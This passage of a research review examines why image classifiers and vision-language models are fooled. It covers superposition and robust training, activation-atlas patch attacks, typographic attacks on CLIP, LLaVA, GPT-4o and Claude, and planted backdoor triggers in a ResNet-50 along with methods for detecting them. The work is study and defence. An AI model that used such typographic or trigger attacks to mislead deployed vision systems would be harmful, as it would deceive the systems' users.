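If the 50 changes had random signs, the typical total would be about √50 × 0.005 ≈ 0.035. A constant of −0.1 would suppress this random total but not the coordinated one, so the coordinated changes would make the wheel detector fire without a wheel. The arithmetic is the same as for the attack on the edge filter, with features in place of pixels. The attacker can also use errors in one layer to cause larger errors in the next.

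Gorton and Lewis give four lines of evidence. The first is a theoretical argument that superposition could account for six known facts about adversarial images. On this account, for example, attacks look like noise because they change many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Robust training reduces accuracy because less overlap leaves room for fewer features, and it makes units clearer because each unit can then represent a single feature. The argument is weaker evidence than an experiment because it explains facts that were already known.

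Two of the experiments use a small artificial network introduced by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In Gorton and Lewis's version, it compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to recover them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

The experimenter knows the features, so they can measure the amount of superposition directly. They can also control it, because the network represents more features when each one is present less often. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, varying how often the features occurred. The networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Vulnerability dropped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, probably because raising one feature then makes the reading of its partner negative, which ReLU sets to zero.

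Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by training the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The resulting networks were harder to attack and stored fewer features per hidden unit. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one. However, the robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the total.

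### Evidence from ResNet-18

The fourth line of evidence comes from real image classifiers. Gorton and Lewis took ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with attack limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5, where 0 means standard training. They trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of each network and compared how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the activations when they could use only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. The error decreased as the networks' robustness increased.

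They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since an autoencoder with few active features should do worse when more features overlap. There is at least one other possible explanation, although they could think of none. If a few strong features account for more of the variation in a robust network, eight active features will rebuild its activations better even if just as many weak features overlap. Their description of the network is puzzling because it gives the four stages 256 to 2,048 channels, the widths of a ResNet-50, whereas a standard ResNet-18 has 64 to 512.

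This experiment also did not change superposition directly, because Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing so in a real network. They could show only that robust training affects a stand-in for superposition. They consider superposition at least one cause of adversarial images and possibly the main one.

### Which attacks the overlaps predict

Stevinson and colleagues showed that in small artificial networks, PGD closely follows the best attack calculated from the overlaps. For a network that compresses its input with weights Wₑ and reads off class c along a direction w_c, the best change for turning class j into class k is

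$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

The attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to how much their directions overlap with the difference between w_k and w_j. In networks with as many hidden units as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful adversarial inputs in 1,000 attempts.

They also used the overlaps to explain why an attack on one network often fools another. When the input features were unrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features occurred in related pairs, 33% transferred. When relationships among all the features fixed the arrangement almost completely, 98% transferred.

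For image classifiers, they put a narrow layer before the class scores of a vision transformer. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". To see whether the overlaps predicted such side effects, they compared the predicted and actual effects on all classes except the original and the target. The correlations for the narrowest and widest layers were:

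| Images | Narrowest layer | Widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 |

For CIFAR-10, the narrowest layer has two units and the widest has ten. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the number of directions along which the activations varied fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

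The geometry explains part of the high correlation. If ten classes share a layer of two units, any attack that moves the activations from "truck" towards "car" has to change the other scores in a largely predictable way. The result shows that overlap determines an attack's side effects, but not that overlap made the attack succeed. As reported earlier, the network was almost equally vulnerable with the narrowest and widest layers.

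### Dropping features that do not survive an attack

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two explanations. On this account, robust training makes a network give up its non-robust features. The network then has fewer features to store, so they overlap less.

Elimadi used the same 100-feature network as Gorton and Lewis, but divided the features into two groups in advance, multiplying the values of 30 "robust" features by 6 and those of 70 "non-robust" ones by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at each of four settings for how often features occurred. The standard network kept all 100 at the two settings where features were rarest.

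The match is exact, but the design makes it very likely. At the rarest setting, a non-robust feature has a value of about 0.19 when it is present. The attack has a length of about 0.9, a tenth of the average input length. It is therefore several times larger than it needs to be to erase or imitate any of these features, and the network loses little by ignoring them. The features in this experiment also have no labels to predict, so they are non-robust only in that they are faint. Elimadi acknowledges that the setup only approximates the original definition.

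Elimadi also reports that dropped features overlapped with others in more harmful ways than kept features did. This claim is harder to assess because a dropped feature's direction has a length of less than 0.01, and it is rescaled to length 1 before its overlap is measured, so the result may mostly reflect chance. The formula given for the overlap also compares the 20 hidden units with one another instead of the 100 features.

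In larger networks, robust training does not always reduce the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained sparse autoencoders on image classifiers and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. They then estimated the effective number of features as

$$F=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, F is about 1.2. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units.

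Adversarial training up to doubled the number of features with two classes, but often lowered it with ten, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features, while the last layers had up to four times as many. A network a quarter as wide showed no such increase in its last layers.

This seems to contradict the ResNet-18 result of Gorton and Lewis, but their networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction on such a hard task. The two studies also used different measures. F rises when a network uses the same features more evenly, even without learning new ones, so a fourfold increase may not mean four times as many features. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the clearer units of every robust network to a smaller set of features.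 Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust training may instead replace shortcuts with features closer to those people use, but they did not measure whether the features were easier to interpret.

Clearer features also do not guarantee a simpler mechanism. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model. Elimadi continued training two copies from the same weights, one normally and the other on attacked inputs. Both copies could complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to" with the right name. The robust copy's activations were 2.65% easier to rebuild with a sparse autoencoder, and 26% fewer features were active at the relevant words.

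Elimadi then counted the connections needed to reproduce a given share of the model's performance on the task:

| Share of performance | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy's mechanism was much simpler only when the account of it had to be nearly complete. The counts come from a coarse grid, so a tie means only that both values fall in the same interval. None of these studies includes the corresponding test on a robust image classifier.

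### Visible patterns in a standard network

Some of the noise in a standard network's pictures may come from the gradient rather than from what the network has learned. Both explanations leave out this possibility. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, left a standard ResNet50 unchanged but altered how the signal passes back through it.

Each ReLU switches an ordinary gradient on or off abruptly, so a tiny change in the image can remove or restore a whole piece of a pattern. Satkiewicz and colleagues replace this switch with a gradual one. For example, an input of 0.1 might let 54% of the signal through, and −0.1 might let 46% through. They soften max-pooling in a similar way, so the signal no longer goes only to the largest activation.

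They then changed photographs by following this signal for ten steps. With "ostrich" as the target, necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostriches. Ordinary gradient ascent with the same settings produced mostly noise. The network had no adversarial training, and the search used no smoothing penalty or image generator.

Satkiewicz and colleagues change the backward pass, as does guided backpropagation, which mostly recovers the input photograph. This is less of a concern for the new patterns, because they depend on the target class and are absent from the photograph. But the method does not follow the direction that raises the score fastest. Like jitter, its averaging favours patterns that persist when the image changes slightly, so it may filter out non-robust features that the network uses. The pictures are good evidence that a standard network has learned visible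 patterns, but they do not show that it relies only on them.

### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations disagree most clearly about a network with no superposition. If attacks depend on overlapping features, such a network should be safe, as Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks were. But every input feature in their task gave evidence on the same scale, so the task had no faint predictive patterns and could not reveal an attack that relies on them. Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s is a better test of whether attacks require overlap. It had no hidden layer to store overlapping features, yet the fast gradient sign method still caused it to misclassify images.

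Superposition is therefore not necessary for attacks on real images, as Stevinson and colleagues accept. It could still be the main cause in deep networks, which have many layers where features can overlap.

The mislabelled training images are not decisive evidence either. Ilyas and colleagues explain the result by saying that the images contain real evidence for the target class that people cannot see. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack activates combinations of useful features, and that a new network can learn from these combinations too. This would require the new network's features to overlap in similar ways, which is plausible because attacks transfer well between networks that arrange their features alike. A more decisive experiment would use artificial images with known faint patterns and a network with enough units to keep every feature separate. If training on mislabelled images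 still worked, overlap could not be the reason.

The experiments that controlled superposition directly, and the one that identified which features robust training drops, used small artificial networks. The mislabelled-image experiment used full-sized classifiers, but it measured their accuracy and did not examine individual units. None of these experiments shows that a particular unit in a robust ResNet-50 looks clearer because an invisible pattern was lost or because overlap was reduced.

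### Reading a unit when the image is adversarial

Suppose an attacked photograph of a truck activates a unit whose visualisation shows a bird's head. If the unit relies on a non-robust feature, the attack has added a faint pattern that also occurs in clean photographs of birds. The visualisation is then incomplete even for clean images, because its constraints have removed that pattern, which normally helps activate the unit.

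If superposition is the cause, the truck image need not contain anything characteristic of birds. The unit would respond because many unrelated features each became slightly more active and their overlaps with the bird-head feature added up. The visualisation may still correctly show what the unit detects in clean photographs, where such combinations are rare.

A researcher could test for each cause. If the attack added a non-robust feature, the same faint pattern should be stronger in clean photographs of birds than in other clean photographs, and removing it from the bird photographs should weaken the unit's response. If the attack exploited overlaps, a sparse autoencoder should show many other features rising slightly, and returning those features to their values on the clean image should stop the unit responding, even with the bird-head feature unchanged. Both tests could succeed for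 the same image, since a network's faint features can also overlap.

In a robust network, the visualisation is a better guide to an attacked image. Engstrom and colleagues found that changing a photograph to match another image's activations added some visible features of that image, even when they allowed only a small change. If a bird-head unit in such a network fires strongly on the truck, it is reasonable to look for something like a beak or an eye. An attacker who can make larger changes may have drawn one, in which case the visualisation correctly explains why the network gave the wrong label.

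## Using visualisations to predict which visible objects and words will mislead a network

Researchers can use visualisations to predict which objects or words will mislead a network when added to an image. If a visualisation suggests that a network associates baseballs with sharks, for example, pasting a baseball into a photograph of another animal should make the label "shark" more likely. People can see the added object or word and compare it with a unit's visualisation, whereas an imperceptible attack leaves nothing in the image for them to compare.

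### The Activation Atlas

The shark example comes from Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They wanted an overview of what a whole layer of InceptionV1 responds to. Since units rarely act alone, they visualised combinations of activations that often occur together:

1. Run one million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network. For each one, pick a random position in the layer, away from the edges, and record the activations of all channels there.
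2. Use UMAP to place the one million lists of activations on a plane, so that similar lists lie close together.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the lists in each cell.
4. Optimise an image from noise to show what each average represents.
5. Label each cell with the class whose score it raises most, estimated by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the score.

In the fourth step, let v be the average for a cell and h the activations that the generated image produces. The search maximises

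$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}}$$

which is the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine similarity. Suppose v is (3, 4). An image with activations (0, 15) has a dot product of 60, and one with (6, 8) has only 50, although its activations are in exactly the right proportions. With n = 1, the values become 48 and 50, so the search prefers the second image.

The resulting atlas looks like a map. In a middle layer, animal heads fill one region, and sandy ground gradually turns into beaches and then open water. The atlas's detail depends on the size of its cells, because averaging over a large cell can hide an important pattern. The atlas also shows only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, so it would miss one that only an adversarial image produces.

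### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged the pictures by how much more they supported one class than the other. One picture that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like a baseball, and the class it supported most was "baseball". They suggest that the same detector responds to a baseball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

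They then pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Another comparison suggested that the network used its steam-locomotive detector to recognise the air tanks of scuba divers, so they added a similar metallic shape to a photograph of a snorkeller. From a third comparison, they predicted that adding noodles would change the label "frying pan" to "wok". The noodles had a weaker effect, which fits the atlas, where noodles favoured "wok" only slightly.

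In a broader test, Carter and colleagues applied sets of ten patches to 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the predicted class in about two in five photographs, or half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that their patch was not simply covering evidence for the original class.

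These results are good evidence that the objects affect the label, but weaker evidence for the explanation about stitching and teeth, which would need a further test, such as pasting in a plain white ball. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that patches optimised by computer mislead networks far more reliably than their own, which are interesting because people chose them after looking at the visualisations.

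### Units that respond to a thing and its name

In 2005, neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar units in CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-caption model. One responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to spiders and to the written word "spider". By contrast, a person-detecting unit in InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

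For each unit, Goh and colleagues looked at feature visualisations, dataset examples and the English words that activated it most when shown as images. Of a sample of 50 units, they judged 76% interpretable and another 18% polysemantic. They found feature visualisation difficult to apply to the largest CLIP models and could not explain why.

The synthetic pictures were only partly responsible for what followed. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man unit from dataset examples. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read and proposed using written words to attack it.

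Such attacks should work because a few units can strongly influence a class. When Goh and colleagues built a simple ImageNet classifier that used about three of CLIP's units per class, the right label was among its top five for 56.4% of images. OpenAI's summary of the work describes a finance unit that responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Writing dollar signs on a photograph of a dog should therefore raise the score for "piggy bank", and it can change the label.

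### From an apple to a thousand photographs

Goh and colleagues first tried the idea on household objects with handwritten labels. In the best-known example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a label that read "iPod". To measure how often such attacks succeed, they printed a word eight times at fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the text changed the top label to the target.

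| Target class | Text | How they found the text | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Inspecting units | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Searching class names | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | Inspecting units | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | Three dollar signs | Inspecting units | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The most successful attack in the experiment reached 97%. Searching class names for short, effective words requires no visualisation, so "shark" is not evidence that inspecting units helps. "Meow" and the dollar signs are better evidence because neither is the name of its target class, but both failed on more than half the photographs. Goh and colleagues also chose texts that already looked promising, so the table does not show how often a guess based on a unit is right.

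Better-worded labels reduce the problem considerably. If one of the available labels mentions both an apple and a note reading "iPod", CLIP is less likely to choose "iPod", so its activations evidently retain some information about the apple. CLIP is also vulnerable to small pixel changes. *Pixels still beat text* compared these with handwritten class names on CIFAR-10 and found that the pixel changes could very easily switch CLIP's prediction from one class to another.

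### Handwritten notes and newer models

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, tested whether later models still make this mistake. They took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside a note reading "taxi". For comparison, they made a ​control version of each photograph, covering the writing with the colour of the note. Each model had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

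Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The table includes some of these and some models that can also hold a conversation:

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion weights | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion weights | 99.0% | 84.9% |
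| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The two CLIP models did worse than guessing because they chose the written word more often than the object. Both LLaVA models use the ViT-L-14-336 version of CLIP to process images, so the larger one's advantage must come from the parts of the model after the image encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues say that larger language models compensate for a vulnerable image encoder, but larger models did not always score higher. The version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights scored 52.0%, while the version with 4 billion scored 58.1%.

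Training data also affects how easily a model is misled. Models with the same ViT-B-16 design scored between 68.4% and 91.8%, depending on the images they were trained on. One of the more vulnerable models was trained on images that an OpenAI CLIP model had selected as good matches for their captions. That selection may have favoured images in which the caption's words are visible, and so passed on CLIP's reliance on text to the new model.

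GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, but work from 2026 shows that the problem persists. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant text still misleads the CLIP encoders inside many vision-language models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) uses printed stickers to test household robots. It also describes SceneTAP, an attack that uses a language model to choose wording that suits the scene and place it where it is most likely to deceive. The attack misled leading vision-language models even in physical surroundings.

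Researchers have also tested which parts of CLIP pass on information about text in an image. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations to find where this information appears. *Dyslexify* (2026), the later version of that paper, identifies a set of attention heads, each of which carries out part of a layer's attention operation. Switching off these heads improved performance on a set of images with misleading words by up to 22%, without retraining. Switching heads off is a stronger test than finding a unit that responds to text, because it shows that the heads contribute to the mistake.

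### A small pattern that stands for a class

An automated search can also find a visible pattern that misleads a network. In *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021) looked for a small set of pixels that would make a ResNet-50 assign almost any image to a chosen class. They took the pixels from a single "canvas" image, usually a photograph that the network confidently assigned to that class.

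A mask m gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1, which sets how much of the canvas x_c replaces the other image x_n:

$$\tilde{x}=m\odot x_c+(1-m)\odot x_n$$

The search changes only the mask. It lowers

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log f_y(\tilde{x})+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where f_y is the probability of the chosen class and n is the size of the image. The first term rewards a misleading pattern, and the second favours a small one. The search uses many different images x_n, so the pattern has to work on all of them. At the end, Zhao and colleagues keep the pixels with the highest mask values, typically 5% of the image, and discard the rest.

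A pattern's predictive power is the share of other images it moves into its class, divided by the network's accuracy on real photographs of that class. For example, the pattern for the tench, a fish, moved 56% of other images into the tench class. The network recognised 92% of real tench, so the pattern's predictive power was 0.61. At a size of 5%, predictive power averaged 0.59 for CIFAR-10 and 0.70 for 50 ImageNet classes.

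Dividing by the network's accuracy on real examples inflates the scores of classes that it recognises poorly. The pattern for "chain" scored 2.39 because it worked on 62% of images while the network recognised only 26% of real chains. Undoing the division gives an average success rate of about half for the ImageNet patterns, though some did much worse, and the one for spaghetti squash worked on 13% of images.

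The patterns often look like the object. This is less surprising when their pixels come from a photograph of it, but pixels from a plain white canvas also formed recognisable shapes with similar predictive power. When Zhao and colleagues let the search also change the canvas's colours, the ImageNet patterns became meaningless pixels, mostly in the corners. Restricting the search to unaltered pixels therefore helps keep the patterns readable, as constraints do in feature visualisation.

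Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to networks with a planted trigger, a pattern that an attacker teaches a network to associate with a particular label by adding it to some training images and changing their labels. With the pattern limited to 1% of the image, the search found something close to the real trigger in networks trained on CIFAR-10. In an ordinary network, patterns of that size had an average predictive power of only 0.03, so a very small pattern that works well is a warning sign. But they judged the resemblance by eye, and their method suits triggers that occupy only a few pixels.

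### Twelve planted triggers

A planted trigger has the advantage that the researchers know the right answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used this to test how well visualisations help people find a fault. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 by training it further on altered or relabelled ImageNet photographs, which lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 points. There were four triggers of each type:

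| Type | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | A smiley makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin makes any image "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | A fork makes the image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on images of one class. For example, a green star worked only on images of wallets. The object triggers most resemble ordinary faults because they involve no editing of the image.

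Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods. Four were feature visualisation methods, which either searched in Fourier coordinates or used a small network to calculate each pixel's colour from its position. Each targeted either the output unit for the wrong class or ten units in the layer before it. The other three were TABOR, which tries to reconstruct planted triggers, and two methods that make patches to fool the network. One of the patch methods searches through the internal values of an image generator.

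They added two new methods. The first trains a generator to produce many misleading patches. The second, SNAFUE, selects pieces of real photographs whose activations resemble those of a synthetic misleading patch. For every method and trigger, participants saw the ten best of 100 images and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The study had 1,000 participants, 100 for each of the nine methods and 100 for all nine together.

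With the best single method, people found the right trigger 49% of the time on average. TABOR and the Fourier visualisations did not convincingly help. Visualising the output unit with the pixel-colouring network was among the best approaches, along with SNAFUE and the two methods that used image generators. Showing people all nine sets of images gave the highest score, but not by a significant margin. None of the methods revealed the style triggers.

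Pictures of the ten inner units were less useful than pictures of the output unit. Casper and colleagues think that the network recognises a trigger through a combination of units, and that the ten pictures included many irrelevant patterns. This is a problem for explaining a mistake one unit at a time. They chose these ten units because increasing their activations most raised the score for the wrong class, so the units were relevant to that class even if their pictures did not reveal the trigger.

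Attribution maps start from an image that already contains the trigger, which makes the task easier. Even so, most of the 16 methods Casper and colleagues tried were little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating a patch.

### Guessing four secret triggers

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report on a contest that used the same network. An entry by Jieun Yun and colleagues beat the 49% record with an improved patch generator. A second challenge asked entrants to guess four secret object triggers by any method:

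| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Right | "Barrel" | "White dog" | "Boxing gloves" |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Right | Right | Right | "Christmas tree" |
| Moore and colleagues | Right | "Basket" | Right | Right |
| Nicolson | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Yun and colleagues | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. This is more impressive than the same score on a multiple-choice test, because the entrants had no list of options. But they were researchers who could study the network for as long as they liked.

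Triggers can be hard to find among a network's natural associations. Nguyen guessed that boxing gloves were the trigger for "punching bag", but it was a potted plant. The network could easily have learned to associate gloves with punching bags from ordinary photographs, so the method may have found a real association instead of the planted one. Tagade and Rumbelow, who used a form of activation maximisation, also found that strong natural features tended to hide the trigger.

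The two perfect entries dealt with this by comparing the altered network with an ordinary one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, tests how sensitive a class score is to concepts named in words, without making any pictures, and lists the concepts that matter more to the altered network. This works well for a planted trigger, but it could miss a fault that both networks share, such as associating baseballs with sharks.

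### Why visible patterns are easier to predict

The constraints that keep a visualisation readable let it show large shapes, such as a baseball or a printed word, but remove the fine patterns that an imperceptible attack can use.

The units may also be working normally when a pasted object misleads the network. A baseball detector should respond to a pasted baseball, and the mistake arises because that response also counts as evidence for a shark. By contrast, Dong and colleagues' imperceptible attacks made a bird-head unit fire when no bird's head was present.

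The predictions are also less demanding than explanations of imperceptible attacks. Carter and colleagues had to name one object that would change many labels, whereas an explanation has to account for a change that may be spread over hundreds of features. Carter and colleagues could also choose their cases. They state that some comparisons between classes reveal no useful patch and some pictures in the atlas have no effect, but they do not count these failures. In the experiments with planted triggers, the failures can be counted, and they include all four style triggers and five of the 20 guesses about the secret triggers. Casper and colleagues caution that networks tend to associate planted triggers very strongly with their labels, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. To measure how reliable such predictions are for an ordinary network, researchers would need to record every prediction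 before testing it and report those that fail.
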